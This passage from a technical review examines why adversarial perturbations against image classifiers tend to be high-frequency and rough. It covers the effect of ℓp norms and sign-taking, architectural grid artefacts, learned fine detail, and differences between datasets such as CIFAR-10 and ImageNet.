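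TV gives a firmer answer in flat regions, where it starts at zero and any perturbation that varies across the region raises it. Suppose each pixel moves by ε in a random direction, independently of the others. Half the time two neighbours move together and stay equal, and half the time they move apart and end up 2ε apart. Each neighbouring difference therefore grows by ε on average. If the two pixels already differed by g, the average increase is

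ε − g/2 when g < 2ε, and 0 otherwise

At a budget of 8/255, the increase in roughness vanishes where neighbouring pixels already differ by at least 16 grey levels, but most neighbours in an ordinary photograph differ by less. At 1/255 it vanishes at two grey levels, so areas with fine texture or camera noise add almost nothing. Overexposed white areas gain only half as much roughness as other flat areas, because pixels already at the maximum value of 1 cannot go higher. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the perturbation is visible in the photograph's background, and minimising TV nearly removes it there.

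At an edge, as in the eight-pixel example, the difference can shrink or grow by up to 2ε, depending on the signs. Even if an attack shrank the difference at every edge by the full 2ε and looked like random signs everywhere else, TV would fall only if edges made up at least a third of all neighbouring pairs. That is possible for a picture of gravel but unlikely for a portrait against a plain wall.

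### Measurements on pairs of images

Few studies appear to report a plain roughness score for each image before and after an attack. Most measure something related.

Cha, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *NCIS*, used PGD to attack 1,000 ImageNet photographs at five budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, then cut 100 random patches from each of the 5,000 perturbations. Within the patches, the perturbation averaged close to zero and its values were spread roughly symmetrically around the average. A nonzero perturbation that averages zero must vary across the patch, so it raises the TV of any patch that was originally flat.

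The result is less informative for textured patches, because neither the average nor the symmetry depends on how the pixels are arranged. For example, a patch with +ε throughout its left half and −ε throughout its right half passes both tests but contains only a single step.

Cha and colleagues also repeatedly blurred 1,000 clean images and versions of them attacked with a budget of 16/255. The two versions ended up almost equally far from the clean original. This is consistent with the perturbation being mostly fine detail, but heavy blurring removes so much of the photograph that any faint perturbation would soon make little difference to the distance. The classifier's accuracy is better evidence. After seven rounds of blurring, a ResNet-152 network correctly labelled 44.92% of attacked ImageNet validation images, although the attack was not designed to account for the blurring.

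Another approach is to check whether an attack disturbs the regular statistics of natural images. Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, rescale each pixel by its surroundings:

Î(i, j) = ( I(i, j) − μ(i, j) ) / ( σ(i, j) + c )

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation in a 7 by 7 pixel window, weighted towards the centre, and c is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. For the paper's example image, the histogram of Î is bell-shaped for the clean version and has a noticeably different shape for each of the FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner versions.

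Dividing by σ makes this measure sensitive but also removes most of the information about how much roughness the attack added. If the attack adds +ε or −ε at random to each pixel in a flat area, σ is about ε, so Î is near +1 or −1 whether ε is 1/255 or 8/255. Kherchouche and colleagues also multiply each pixel's Î by that of its neighbour in each of four directions. These products are closer to a roughness measure, since they are mostly positive where brightness changes slowly and mostly negative where it alternates from pixel to pixel.

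Zago, Baldissera and colleagues (2021), in *Benford's law*, used the first digits of image gradients. Benford's law predicts that in many natural collections of numbers the first digit is d with probability

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Zago and colleagues computed the size of the brightness gradient at each pixel, and measured how far its first digits departed from the law. They did this for 1,000 images from each of three collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most attacked images departed further from the law than clean ones. With the best threshold, this separated 94.7% of images under ℓ∞ PGD and 81.8% under ℓ2 PGD.

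However, a departure from Benford's law doesn't measure roughness, since multiplying every gradient by ten would make an image much rougher without changing any first digits. In an ℓ∞ attack, when every pixel in a flat area moves by exactly ε, the horizontal and vertical gradients there can only be multiples of 2ε, which favours a few first digits over the rest. This may be a simpler explanation for the stronger ℓ∞ result.

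Some measures of change also don't show whether an attack made an image rougher or smoother. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* compares 512 pairs of original and attacked ImageNet images, covering five networks and two attacks, PGD and AutoAttack. The relative change in amplitude tends to grow with frequency, but the calculation takes the absolute value of each change before averaging, so a 10% loss in amplitude counts the same as a 10% gain.

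Two other studies report the direction of the change, and in both, some attacks seem to weaken image detail. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016) examines how AlexNet's first layer responds to images attacked with L-BFGS, the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. The most extreme responses were smaller than for normal images, which might mean that the attack had weakened strong signals in the original. First-layer filters respond largely to edges, so a negative cross term would have this effect, but the attacked images could still contain more fine noise elsewhere.

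The other study concerns super-resolvers, networks that enlarge low-resolution images. Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features*, altered the weights of three super-resolvers so that the enlarged images fooled a classifier, then ran the same inputs through the clean and altered versions. The attack greatly increased the average power at the highest frequencies in images from EDSR and SwinIR, but lowered it at most of those frequencies in images from SRCNN. A detector trained only on EDSR and SwinIR labelled every attacked SRCNN image as clean.

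These attacks show that an image can fool a classifier while having less fine detail than its clean counterpart. But they change a network instead of adding a limited perturbation to a photograph, so they aren't evidence of how often FGSM or PGD makes an image smoother.

### Random noise as a control

Where attacks make images rougher, random noise of the same size does too. A fair test therefore compares clean, attacked and noisy versions of each image.

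In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial and random perturbations on ImageNet with a ResNet50 network. A gradient-based attack succeeded on 94.2% of the images. For each of these, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was ten times the ℓ2 norm of the smallest adversarial perturbation they found. Only 2.5% of the images were misclassified under even one of the random perturbations. For VGG19 the figure was 1.4%.

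The noise was far rougher than the attacks. Nearly all the volume of such a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so almost every random perturbation had about ten times the ℓ₂ norm of the adversarial one. Since E(δ) / ‖δ‖₂² is about 4 for independent noise and at most 8 for any perturbation, the noise had at least about 50 times the squared-gradient energy of the adversarial perturbation.

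Noise fooled networks more often on smaller images. Sutton and colleagues also trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. Among the test images on which an attack could fool the network, noise with twice the norm of the adversarial perturbation fooled it on 0.17%, noise with five times the norm on 2.57%, and noise with ten times the norm on 40.57% (medians over the pairs of classes).

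Dimension explains much of this difference. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that a linear classifier with d inputs can withstand random noise √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation, up to a constant factor. Only the component of the noise that points towards the decision boundary matters, and for noise in a random direction that component is typically about 1/√d of the noise's total size. For a 32-by-32 colour image √d is about 55, and for a 224-by-224 one it is about 388.

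More recent work finds a similar contrast in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gradually removed high frequencies from 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how far CLIP's internal description of each image moved. The descriptions of images with Gaussian noise of up to 4/255 behaved almost exactly like those of clean images, but the descriptions of images attacked with PGD or AutoAttack changed abruptly, even at a budget of 1/255.

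Enough noise can fool a classifier. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors in noise and adversarial examples are two forms of the same phenomenon. This is compatible with the results above. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ makes a network mislabel a 224-by-224 colour photograph 1% of the time. If the decision boundary is roughly flat nearby, it is 2.3σ from the photograph, while the noise has a length of about 388σ. An attacker who knows the right direction can then succeed with a perturbation about 170 times smaller than the noise. In this calculation, which doesn't involve roughness, both kinds of error come from a nearby boundary.

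A detector that responds to any added roughness will also flag harmless noise, such as grain from a camera in poor light. In *Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2020) guarded against this by adding a noisy copy of every clean image to their detector's training set and labelling it harmless. Their detector uses the classifier's internal responses rather than the image's roughness, but a roughness detector needs the same precaution.

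### Why a difference within pairs may not separate the groups

How well roughness scores separate attacked images from clean ones depends on how much an attack changes each image's score relative to the spread of clean scores. Suppose an attack raises every image's score by exactly 0.1, and clean scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Every attacked image is then rougher than its original, but the shift is only a fifth of a standard deviation, so the two groups' scores overlap heavily.

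The usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is the AUC, or area under the curve. The curve plots the share of attacked images that a detector catches against the share of clean images it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect separation. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and a shift of s,

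AUC = Φ( s / (σ√2) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In the example this is Φ(0.14), or about 0.56. The table gives the results for larger shifts, along with the share of attacks a detector catches if it wrongly flags 5% of clean images.

| Shift ÷ standard deviation | AUC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the example) | 0.56 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% |
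| 2 | 0.92 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% |

A statistically significant difference can therefore be of little practical use. With 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, the gap of 0.1 between the averages would be about 4.5 standard errors. That is very strong evidence of a difference, but the same detector would still miss 93% of attacks.

Comparing an attacked image with its own original is easy to confuse with comparing attacked images with clean images in general. Yang and colleagues offer a proof that a straight boundary can separate adversarial examples from clean images if the attack moves an image's features further than clean images normally vary. But they draw the boundary halfway between one image and its own attacked copy. Such a boundary exists for any two different points, however close, and may be useless for other images. A detector would also need the clean original to build it.

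The shift ranges from very large to slight. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* describes FGSM images whose weights on the late principal components had a variance more than ten standard deviations above the clean average, so the two groups barely overlapped. Images from gentler attacks are much harder to separate from clean ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*, tested a detector based on the Spatial Rich Model's tables of neighbouring pixels. On ImageNet it was 99.68% accurate against PGD with a budget of 0.03, but only 65.62% accurate against DDN, an attack that searches for a very small ℓ2 perturbation.

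## Why do gradient-based attacks produce fine-grained patterns?

A perturbation's roughness can come from the attack's search method, the network's design, or what the network learned from its training images. The attack's contribution is easiest to see on a linear classifier, where one can calculate the perturbation directly from the weights.

### Linear classifiers and the effect of taking signs

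For a two-class linear classifier, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is the DeepFool step, which is a multiple of the weight vector w, so

E(δ) / ‖δ‖₂² = E(w) / ‖w‖₂²

where E is squared-gradient energy. The perturbation is exactly as rough as the weights. If the weights form broad blotches, so does the perturbation, and an ℓ2 attack adds no roughness of its own.

An ℓ∞ attack can add high frequencies that are not in the model's weights. For a linear model, the best ℓ∞ perturbation is ε times the sign of each weight (or the opposite sign, depending on the class), so it ignores the weights' sizes. If the weights form a slow sine wave, the perturbation is a square wave with abrupt steps. Only 81% of a square wave's energy is at the original frequency, and the other 19% is at three, five, seven and higher odd multiples of it. Frequencies too high for the pixel grid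 appear as other frequencies (aliasing). Maiya and colleagues saw this effect when they tried to confine attacks to chosen frequencies. Their ℓ2 perturbations stayed within the chosen set, but their ℓ∞ perturbations did not strictly stay within it, because taking signs moved some low-frequency content into the high frequencies.

Taking signs increases roughness by a larger factor when the weights are smoother. Suppose the weights form a Gaussian random pattern in which neighbouring pixels have a correlation of r. The ratio E(w) / ‖w‖₂² is then 4(1 − r), and taking signs changes the correlation from r to (2/π) arcsin r. At r = 0.99 the ratio rises ninefold, from 0.04 to 0.36. At r = 0.9 it nearly triples, from 0.40 to 1.15. At r = 0, where the weights are independent noise, it stays at 4.

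Maiya and colleagues repeated their frequency analysis with an ℓ2 attack and saw the same behaviour as with ℓ∞. This is weak evidence about the effect of taking the gradient's sign, because they plotted the gradient of the network's highest output score rather than the perturbation that the attack makes from it.

### Norms between 1 and 2

For other norms, the perturbation that changes a linear classifier's score the most has

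|δᵢ| ∝ |wᵢ|^(1/(p − 1))

as long as no pixel reaches 0 or 1. At p = 2 the exponent is 1, which gives back the weights. As p falls towards 1 the exponent grows without limit, and nearly all of the budget goes to the pixel with the largest weight. A single altered pixel is as rough as independent noise by this measure. The table shows the result for Gaussian weights with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours.

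| p | Exponent | E(δ) / ‖δ‖₂² |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | Very large | Close to 4 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 1.67 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| ∞ | 0 | 1.15 |

Most of the gain in smoothness comes before p = 1.5. The perturbation is smoothest at p = 2 and gets rougher beyond that.

Duhme and colleagues tested this in real networks by attacking five convolutional models (three ResNets and two VGGs) and four transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how strongly each patch influences the others. They had fine-tuned each model on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes), Flowers102 (photographs of flowers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 and set each budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its value on clean images. On average, smoothness rose with p and levelled off near p = 1.4, much as we would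 expect from the linear calculation. The value of p that best combined smoothness with sparsity, meaning that a few pixels account for most of the change, was about 1.3 for convolutional models and usually 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers.

Their results also show that the search algorithm affects the perturbations separately from the norm. Their main attack works only for p above 1, so they used a different attack at p = 1 and ran the main one at p = 1.01 for comparison. The two norms are almost identical, yet the perturbations at p = 1 were noticeably smoother and less sparse than those at p = 1.01.

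Besides not correcting for the size of the perturbations, the study has two limits. Duhme and colleagues rescaled its curves separately for each model and dataset, so the curves show where smoothness rises but not by how much, and they can't show whether convolutional models have rougher perturbations than transformers. The study also stops at p = 2, so it doesn't cover the ℓ∞ attacks that most researchers use. Given the linear calculation, it would be a mistake to assume that the plateau extends to those attacks.

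### Grid patterns in the gradients of deep networks

In a deep network, the gradient at the current image takes the place of w, and it is usually rough even before the attack modifies it. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that raw gradients typically look noisy. In its example, a photograph of a gazelle, the pixels with large gradients match the animal only loosely.

Part of this noise comes from how networks shrink images. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step, so a stride of 2 halves the width and height. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the contributions from every filter position that covered it. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains that these positions can overlap unevenly. With a filter 3 pixels wide and a stride of 2, two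 filter positions cover every other pixel in a row, and one covers each of the rest. If all the weights are 1 and every output counts equally, the gradient along the row is 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels get four times the gradient of their diagonal neighbours.

The gradient can vary from pixel to pixel even when the filter covers every pixel equally often. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) applies a 2-by-2 filter with a stride of 2 to a uniform image, so each pixel falls under the filter exactly once. Three of the filter's weights are 1 and the fourth is −1, and the gradient repeats this pattern in every 2-by-2 block of pixels.

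*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes an extreme case in ResNets, where some layers combine a 1-by-1 filter with a stride of 2. Such a layer skips three quarters of its input pixels, which therefore receive no gradient from it. These layers come after the network has shrunk the image, so they leave a coarser grid in the gradient. In a standard ImageNet ResNet, the first such layer's input is a quarter of the image's width, so its grid repeats about every eight image pixels.

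Max-pooling, another way to shrink an image, keeps only the largest value in each block. The pixel with that value receives the block's entire gradient and the others receive none, whereas average pooling divides the gradient equally. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced the gradient backwards through a ResNet50 and found that the gradient's high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so at least some of the roughness does not depend on training. When they replaced max-pooling with average pooling, the gradient's spectrum changed clearly. They found a similar pattern in VGG16.

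Pooling and strides are probably not the only causes. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) proposes that noise arises when irrelevant features pass through ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero inside a network. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering out high frequencies improved explanations of a vision transformer less than those of convolutional networks, and suggest that something else may be happening in transformers.

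### Do these patterns reach the perturbation?

Odena and colleagues speculated that uneven gradients might make adversarial examples worse by giving a few pixels an outsized effect, but they had not investigated this. Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020) provide the most direct evidence that gradient patterns end up in perturbations, in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*. They studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and averaged the spectra of perturbations over 2,975 images from the Cityscapes dataset.

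With the network ICNet, the spectra had the same grid of peaks for all images. The grid appeared under four attacks with different aims, and changing the budget or the number of steps altered only its strength. With a second network, FCN, the pattern was box-shaped. ICNet resizes its data at six points. When Kapoor and colleagues changed the resizing method at those points, the grid changed too, and more advanced methods made it weaker. This is good evidence that the architecture determines that part of the perturbation, although it comes from one dataset and two networks, neither of which was an ordinary image classifier.

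The gradient gives the true slope of the loss at the current image, even though researchers often call its fine-grained patterns artefacts. If half of the gradient's energy is in the high frequencies, then half of the initial rise in loss along the gradient comes from the high frequencies. But the slope may change during a step. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the gradients of ReLU networks can change sharply between images that look identical, and it remains uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the network. A fine pattern that raises the loss over the first hundredth of a step may therefore no longer raise it by the end.

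Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the gradient's fine detail, its high frequencies, carries information. They used the gradient to predict how a network's output would change when they altered an image, f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε∇f(x), then repeated this after removing the high frequencies. The filtered gradient's error was close to the full gradient's, and lower than the error with zeros, shuffled gradients or random noise. They concluded that the high frequencies are not informative and can be treated as noise. This may be true of the alterations they tried, but an attacker who builds a perturbation from the gradient's high frequencies chooses it so that those frequencies affect the output.

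Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, removed the noise from the perturbation instead. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they averaged 2,700 perturbations, computed on 270 networks using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network. They reasoned that noise differs between networks and cancels out, while anything the networks share remains. The averages looked much cleaner and contained recognisable shapes. When the signs of the averages were reversed, people could match them to the photograph's class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

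The averaged perturbations also lowered accuracy more. Menn and colleagues took the sign of each value, multiplied it by 0.02, and tested the result on four networks not used in the averaging. These networks labelled 81.8% of the clean photographs correctly. BIM, an attack that repeats small FGSM steps, reduced their accuracy to 63.3% when the perturbation came from a single ResNet50 and to 13.2% when it was an average.

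This suggests that much of the visible noise is specific to one network and unnecessary for fooling others. The noise may still help fool the network it came from, because three of the four test networks differed from the ResNet50, and a perturbation averaged over 270 networks has an obvious advantage on unfamiliar ones. Taking signs before the test would also have made the averaged patterns somewhat rougher again. Menn and colleagues report no roughness score for either version, so we can't tell how much smoother the successful perturbations were.

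### Small filters and what networks learn

The grid patterns appear even without training, but Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that convolution also affects what a network learns. Many weight settings fit the training images equally well, and the architecture influences which of them training finds. They claim that small filters push training towards settings that depend on high frequencies.

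Their explanation begins with the uncertainty principle for Fourier transforms, which holds that a pattern confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. Take the three-pixel smoothing filter ¼, ½, ¼. It multiplies a wave of frequency ω (in radians per pixel) by (1 + cos ω)/2, so it still passes a four-pixel pattern at half strength. In a linear network made of L convolutions, the overall response at each frequency is the product of the individual responses:

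β̂(ω) = ŵ₁(ω) · ŵ₂(ω) · … · ŵ_L(ω)

so the spread in each filter's spectrum affects the whole network.

The principle alone doesn't explain a preference for high frequencies, since a small blurring filter favours low frequencies and a stack of them favours low frequencies even more. Ortega Caro and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the preference, but their experiments are more convincing. A key step in their outline of the proof is an upper bound on the network's total energy, which by itself does not determine how that energy is distributed across frequencies.

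They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and attacked them mainly with ℓ∞ PGD. Networks with small convolutional filters had clearly high-frequency perturbations, more so with three hidden layers than with one. Networks without convolutions and networks with filters as wide as the image did not. Locally connected networks, which use small filters but learn separate weights for each position, had much less high-frequency energy, particularly the deep ones. The high-frequency pattern therefore depends on both using small filters and reusing them across the image. In a separate test with filters from 3 to 32 pixels wide, networks with smaller filters had a larger share of their learned weights' energy at high frequencies.

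The best test used planted clues. Ortega Caro and colleagues added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, different for each class, in either a low, middle or high range of frequencies. A network that could use the pattern would score close to 100%, while a linear network without it gets only about 41%. These are the accuracies for linear networks with three hidden layers:

| Network | Low-frequency clue | Middle | High |
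|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional filters | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| Image-wide convolutional filters | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Separate small filters for each position | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46% | 41% |

All the networks learned to use the low-frequency clue, but only the one with small, shared filters fully used the high-frequency clue. With one hidden layer, that network's accuracy on the high-frequency clue was only 54%, so depth matters too. Because every network had the same images and clues, the differences must come from the architecture and its training.

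Vision transformers are consistent with this explanation. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained three on CIFAR-10, with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide, and the perturbations for all three had more low-frequency energy than those for a ResNet18. Smaller patches gave higher frequencies. A transformer's first layer is a kind of convolution because it applies the same weights to every patch, and giving each patch its own weights shifted the energy to even lower frequencies. PGD still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for all of these transformers, so the lower-frequency perturbations were no less effective.

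The evidence linking perturbations to learned weights is weaker. If perturbations simply copied the weights, the spectra of the two would match closely, but their rank correlations were only 0.24 to 0.50. Ortega Caro and colleagues suggest that an attack needs only some of the directions a network has learned. Another likely reason is that an ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient component, which would make the match imperfect even for a linear classifier.

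### Predictive detail in the training images

Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between architectures on MNIST, whose handwritten digits have no useful high-frequency detail. A tendency to learn fine detail only has an effect if fine detail in the images helps predict the label.

A linear classifier shows why even faint detail can matter. Suppose the images in two classes vary in the same way, with Gaussian statistics, and differ only in their averages. The best weight for frequency f is then

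w(f) ∝ d(f) / P(f)

where d(f) is the difference between the class averages at that frequency and P(f) is the power of the ordinary variation within a class. Because P(f) falls so steeply in natural images, a wave 32 times finer than another earns the same weight even if the classes differ about a thousand times less at that frequency. Camera noise and limits on the size of the weights would weaken this effect, but it can make the weights much rougher than the images themselves. An ℓ2 perturbation then has the same roughness as those weights.

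Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for such detail in CIFAR-10. They split each image into a coarse part, with frequencies within a radius r of zero, and a fine part with the rest. They show eight test images that a ResNet18 labelled correctly from the fine part but incorrectly from the coarse part, even though the fine part is almost invisible to people and the coarse part looks nearly the same as the original. They found far fewer such cases when they split images by singular values instead, which they take as a sign that the network was using more than random noise.

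Those eight images were selected, and a broader test gave a more modest result. Wang and colleagues trained networks on only the coarse part or only the fine part of each image, then tested them on complete images. Networks trained on the coarse part reached 61.7% accuracy at r = 4 and 77.1% at r = 16, compared with 85.6% for a network trained on complete images. Networks trained on the fine part reached 20.0% at r = 4 and between 9% and 13% at larger radii, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The coarse part is clearly the better guide to the label, but the test probably understates what the fine part contains, because a network trained only on faint outlines and texture may perform poorly on complete images.

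An object detector trained on complete photographs could still detect some objects from fine detail alone. On the COCO dataset, its mean average precision, a standard score for finding and labelling objects, was 35.6% on the original photographs, 27.5% on their coarse parts and 10.7% on their fine parts.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make a network less sensitive to fine detail by smoothing its first-layer filters, adding to each weight a multiple of the neighbouring weights. With the strongest smoothing, accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03 rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. The drop in accuracy on clean images suggests that the network relied on fine detail, although changing the filters without retraining could cause damage for other reasons. The small gain under attack suggests that PGD could fool the network in other ways.

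### Attack, architecture or data?

The experiments show that the attack, the architecture and the data all contribute to the roughness. The switch of algorithm near p = 1 changed the smoothness of the perturbations while the networks and images stayed the same. Kapoor and colleagues' grid stayed the same across attacks and images but changed with the network. The difference between architectures that Ortega Caro and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 disappeared on MNIST. No study here varies all three factors together, so we can't tell what percentage of the roughness comes from each.

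The effects of the architecture are hard to separate entirely from those of the data. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) points out that grid patterns in the gradient also affect the updates to a network's filters during training, so a trained network may retain traces of them.

How much of the roughness comes from the attack probably depends on the network. If the gradient is already close to noise, as it seems to be in many convolutional networks, taking its sign adds little roughness, and most of it comes from the architecture and the data. If the gradient is smooth, taking its sign could cause most of the roughness in an ℓ∞ perturbation, and an ℓ2 attack on the same network would produce a much smoother perturbation.

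## Are adversarial perturbations mostly high-frequency, and does that depend on the dataset?

Adversarial perturbations against ordinarily trained networks usually have energy at every spatial frequency. This makes them much rougher than photographs, although part of each perturbation is low-frequency. The balance between low and high frequencies depends on the dataset, the network and how the network was trained.

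### A flat spectrum is still a rough one

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) attacked a whole test set with PGD and subtracted each clean image from its attacked copy. They averaged the Fourier amplitudes of these differences over the images that the network got wrong. For an ordinarily trained network, the average was about the same at every frequency. The images seem to be from CIFAR-10, because the comparison included an adversarially trained network and they report results for such a network only on that dataset.

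Yin and colleagues correctly describe these perturbations as both evenly distributed across frequencies and more concentrated in the high frequencies than natural images are. Under the power law for natural images, the top half of the frequency range holds only about 25% of a photograph's energy when the image is 32 pixels wide, and about 15% when it is 224 pixels wide. A perturbation with equal power at every frequency has about 75% of its energy there, because that half contains three quarters of the waves in a two-dimensional image.

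The remaining quarter still matters to an attacker, because the perturbation keeps half of its original ℓ2 norm after a filter removes the top half of the frequency range.

By this measure, the average perturbation is about as rough as independent random noise. But the average spectrum could also be flat if half of the perturbations were mostly coarse and the other half mostly fine. Yin and colleagues also caution that the statistics depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation. Their result describes PGD, and another attack could produce a different spectrum.

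Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, also found that perturbations on CIFAR-10 were spread fairly evenly across frequencies. They used DIM, a gradient attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at most steps so that the perturbation also fools other networks. The resizing and padding probably weaken patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, so an attack without them might have produced somewhat more fine detail on the same network. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10 images that contained only low frequencies, the same attack produced mostly low-frequency perturbations. The spectrum can therefore differ between networks trained on different versions of the same dataset.

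### CIFAR-10 compared with larger photographs

Maiya and colleagues compared CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet (64 by 64 pixel images) and ImageNet. They attacked a ResNet-18 with PGD, using a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the others. For each validation image, they computed the gradient of the network's highest output score with respect to the perturbation, applied the cosine transform to it, and averaged the results. The gradient was strongest towards the high frequencies on CIFAR-10, and at low to middle frequencies on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. They concluded that whether adversarial examples are high-frequency or low-frequency depends on the dataset.

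For CIFAR-10, this seems to disagree with the flat spectrum that Yin and colleagues found, but the difference may come from how Maiya and colleagues display their averages. They used histogram equalisation, which reassigns the shades of a picture so that each covers about the same area. This preserves the order of the values but not the distances between them, so a spectrum that rises by 5% from low to high frequencies looks the same as one that rises tenfold. A slight tilt towards high frequencies could therefore look flat in Yin and colleagues' picture and pronounced in Maiya and colleagues' picture.

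Their second test gives accuracies instead. They ran PGD with each step limited to chosen frequencies:

δ = α · sign( D⁻¹( M ⊙ D(∇ₓL) ) )

Here D is the cosine transform, D⁻¹ its inverse, L the loss and α the step size. M is a mask that keeps the chosen frequencies and sets the rest to zero. On CIFAR-10, attacks on a normally trained network succeeded more often at higher frequencies. After adversarial training, low-frequency attacks did more damage than high-frequency ones. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training made the network more robust at all frequencies without changing the overall pattern.

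Because this method takes signs, a "low-frequency" attack in this test also contains some fine detail, which may have contributed to its success.

In a third test, Maiya and colleagues looked at which frequencies the classifier needs. They divided the spectrum into four equal bands and, during training, set a random share of the frequencies in one band to zero. They trained 36 networks per dataset and tested them on images with no frequencies removed. Dropping 90% of the lowest band lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Dropping nearly all of the highest band made little or no difference, except on CIFAR-10.

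The 2, 10 and 35 points reflect the number of classes as well as frequency. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, TinyImageNet 200 and ImageNet 1,000, and a network shown images without most of their coarse colour and shading may still tell a ship from a frog but not one terrier from another. The result for the highest band is more informative. ImageNet is the hardest of the three tasks, so we would expect losing any useful detail to reduce accuracy most there, yet its accuracy barely changed.

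Adversarial training provides another check. Maiya and colleagues trained networks against a mixture of low- and high-frequency perturbations, weighting the low part by λ and the high part by 1 − λ. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, accuracy under attack generally rose with λ. On CIFAR-10 it rose at first and then fell steeply, as we would expect if attacks on that dataset depend heavily on high frequencies. Accuracy also fell steeply on ImageNet, but only at λ = 0.9, which they attribute to neglect of the middle frequencies.

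### Datasets with images of the same size

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, attacked a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with PGD at a budget of 8/255. They filtered the perturbations to keep either the lowest frequencies or an equal number of the highest, then added the filtered versions to the clean images. The high-frequency part lowered accuracy more on CIFAR-10, while the low-frequency part lowered it more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Image size cannot explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because both consist of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs.

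This is good evidence that the dataset matters, because the network design, the attack and the measure were the same throughout. However, the measure was of damage, and the part of a perturbation that does the most damage may not have the most energy.

Huang and colleagues also added single waves of fixed strength to the images. The CIFAR networks were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while the Tiny ImageNet network was much more sensitive to low ones. They propose that white-box attacks concentrate on the frequencies where a network is weak. For small perturbations this is almost true by definition, since the gradient at each frequency is the network's local sensitivity to that frequency. It doesn't explain why the networks are sensitive to different frequencies.

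They compared ordinary networks with networks trained only on low-frequency images and with adversarially trained ones, and found that training affects which frequencies the perturbations use. Perturbations against the networks trained on low-frequency images moved towards low frequencies, as in Bernhard and colleagues' experiment, and worked just as well. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced accuracy from 92.0% on clean images to 0.05%. An attacker who can no longer use fine detail may use coarse detail instead.

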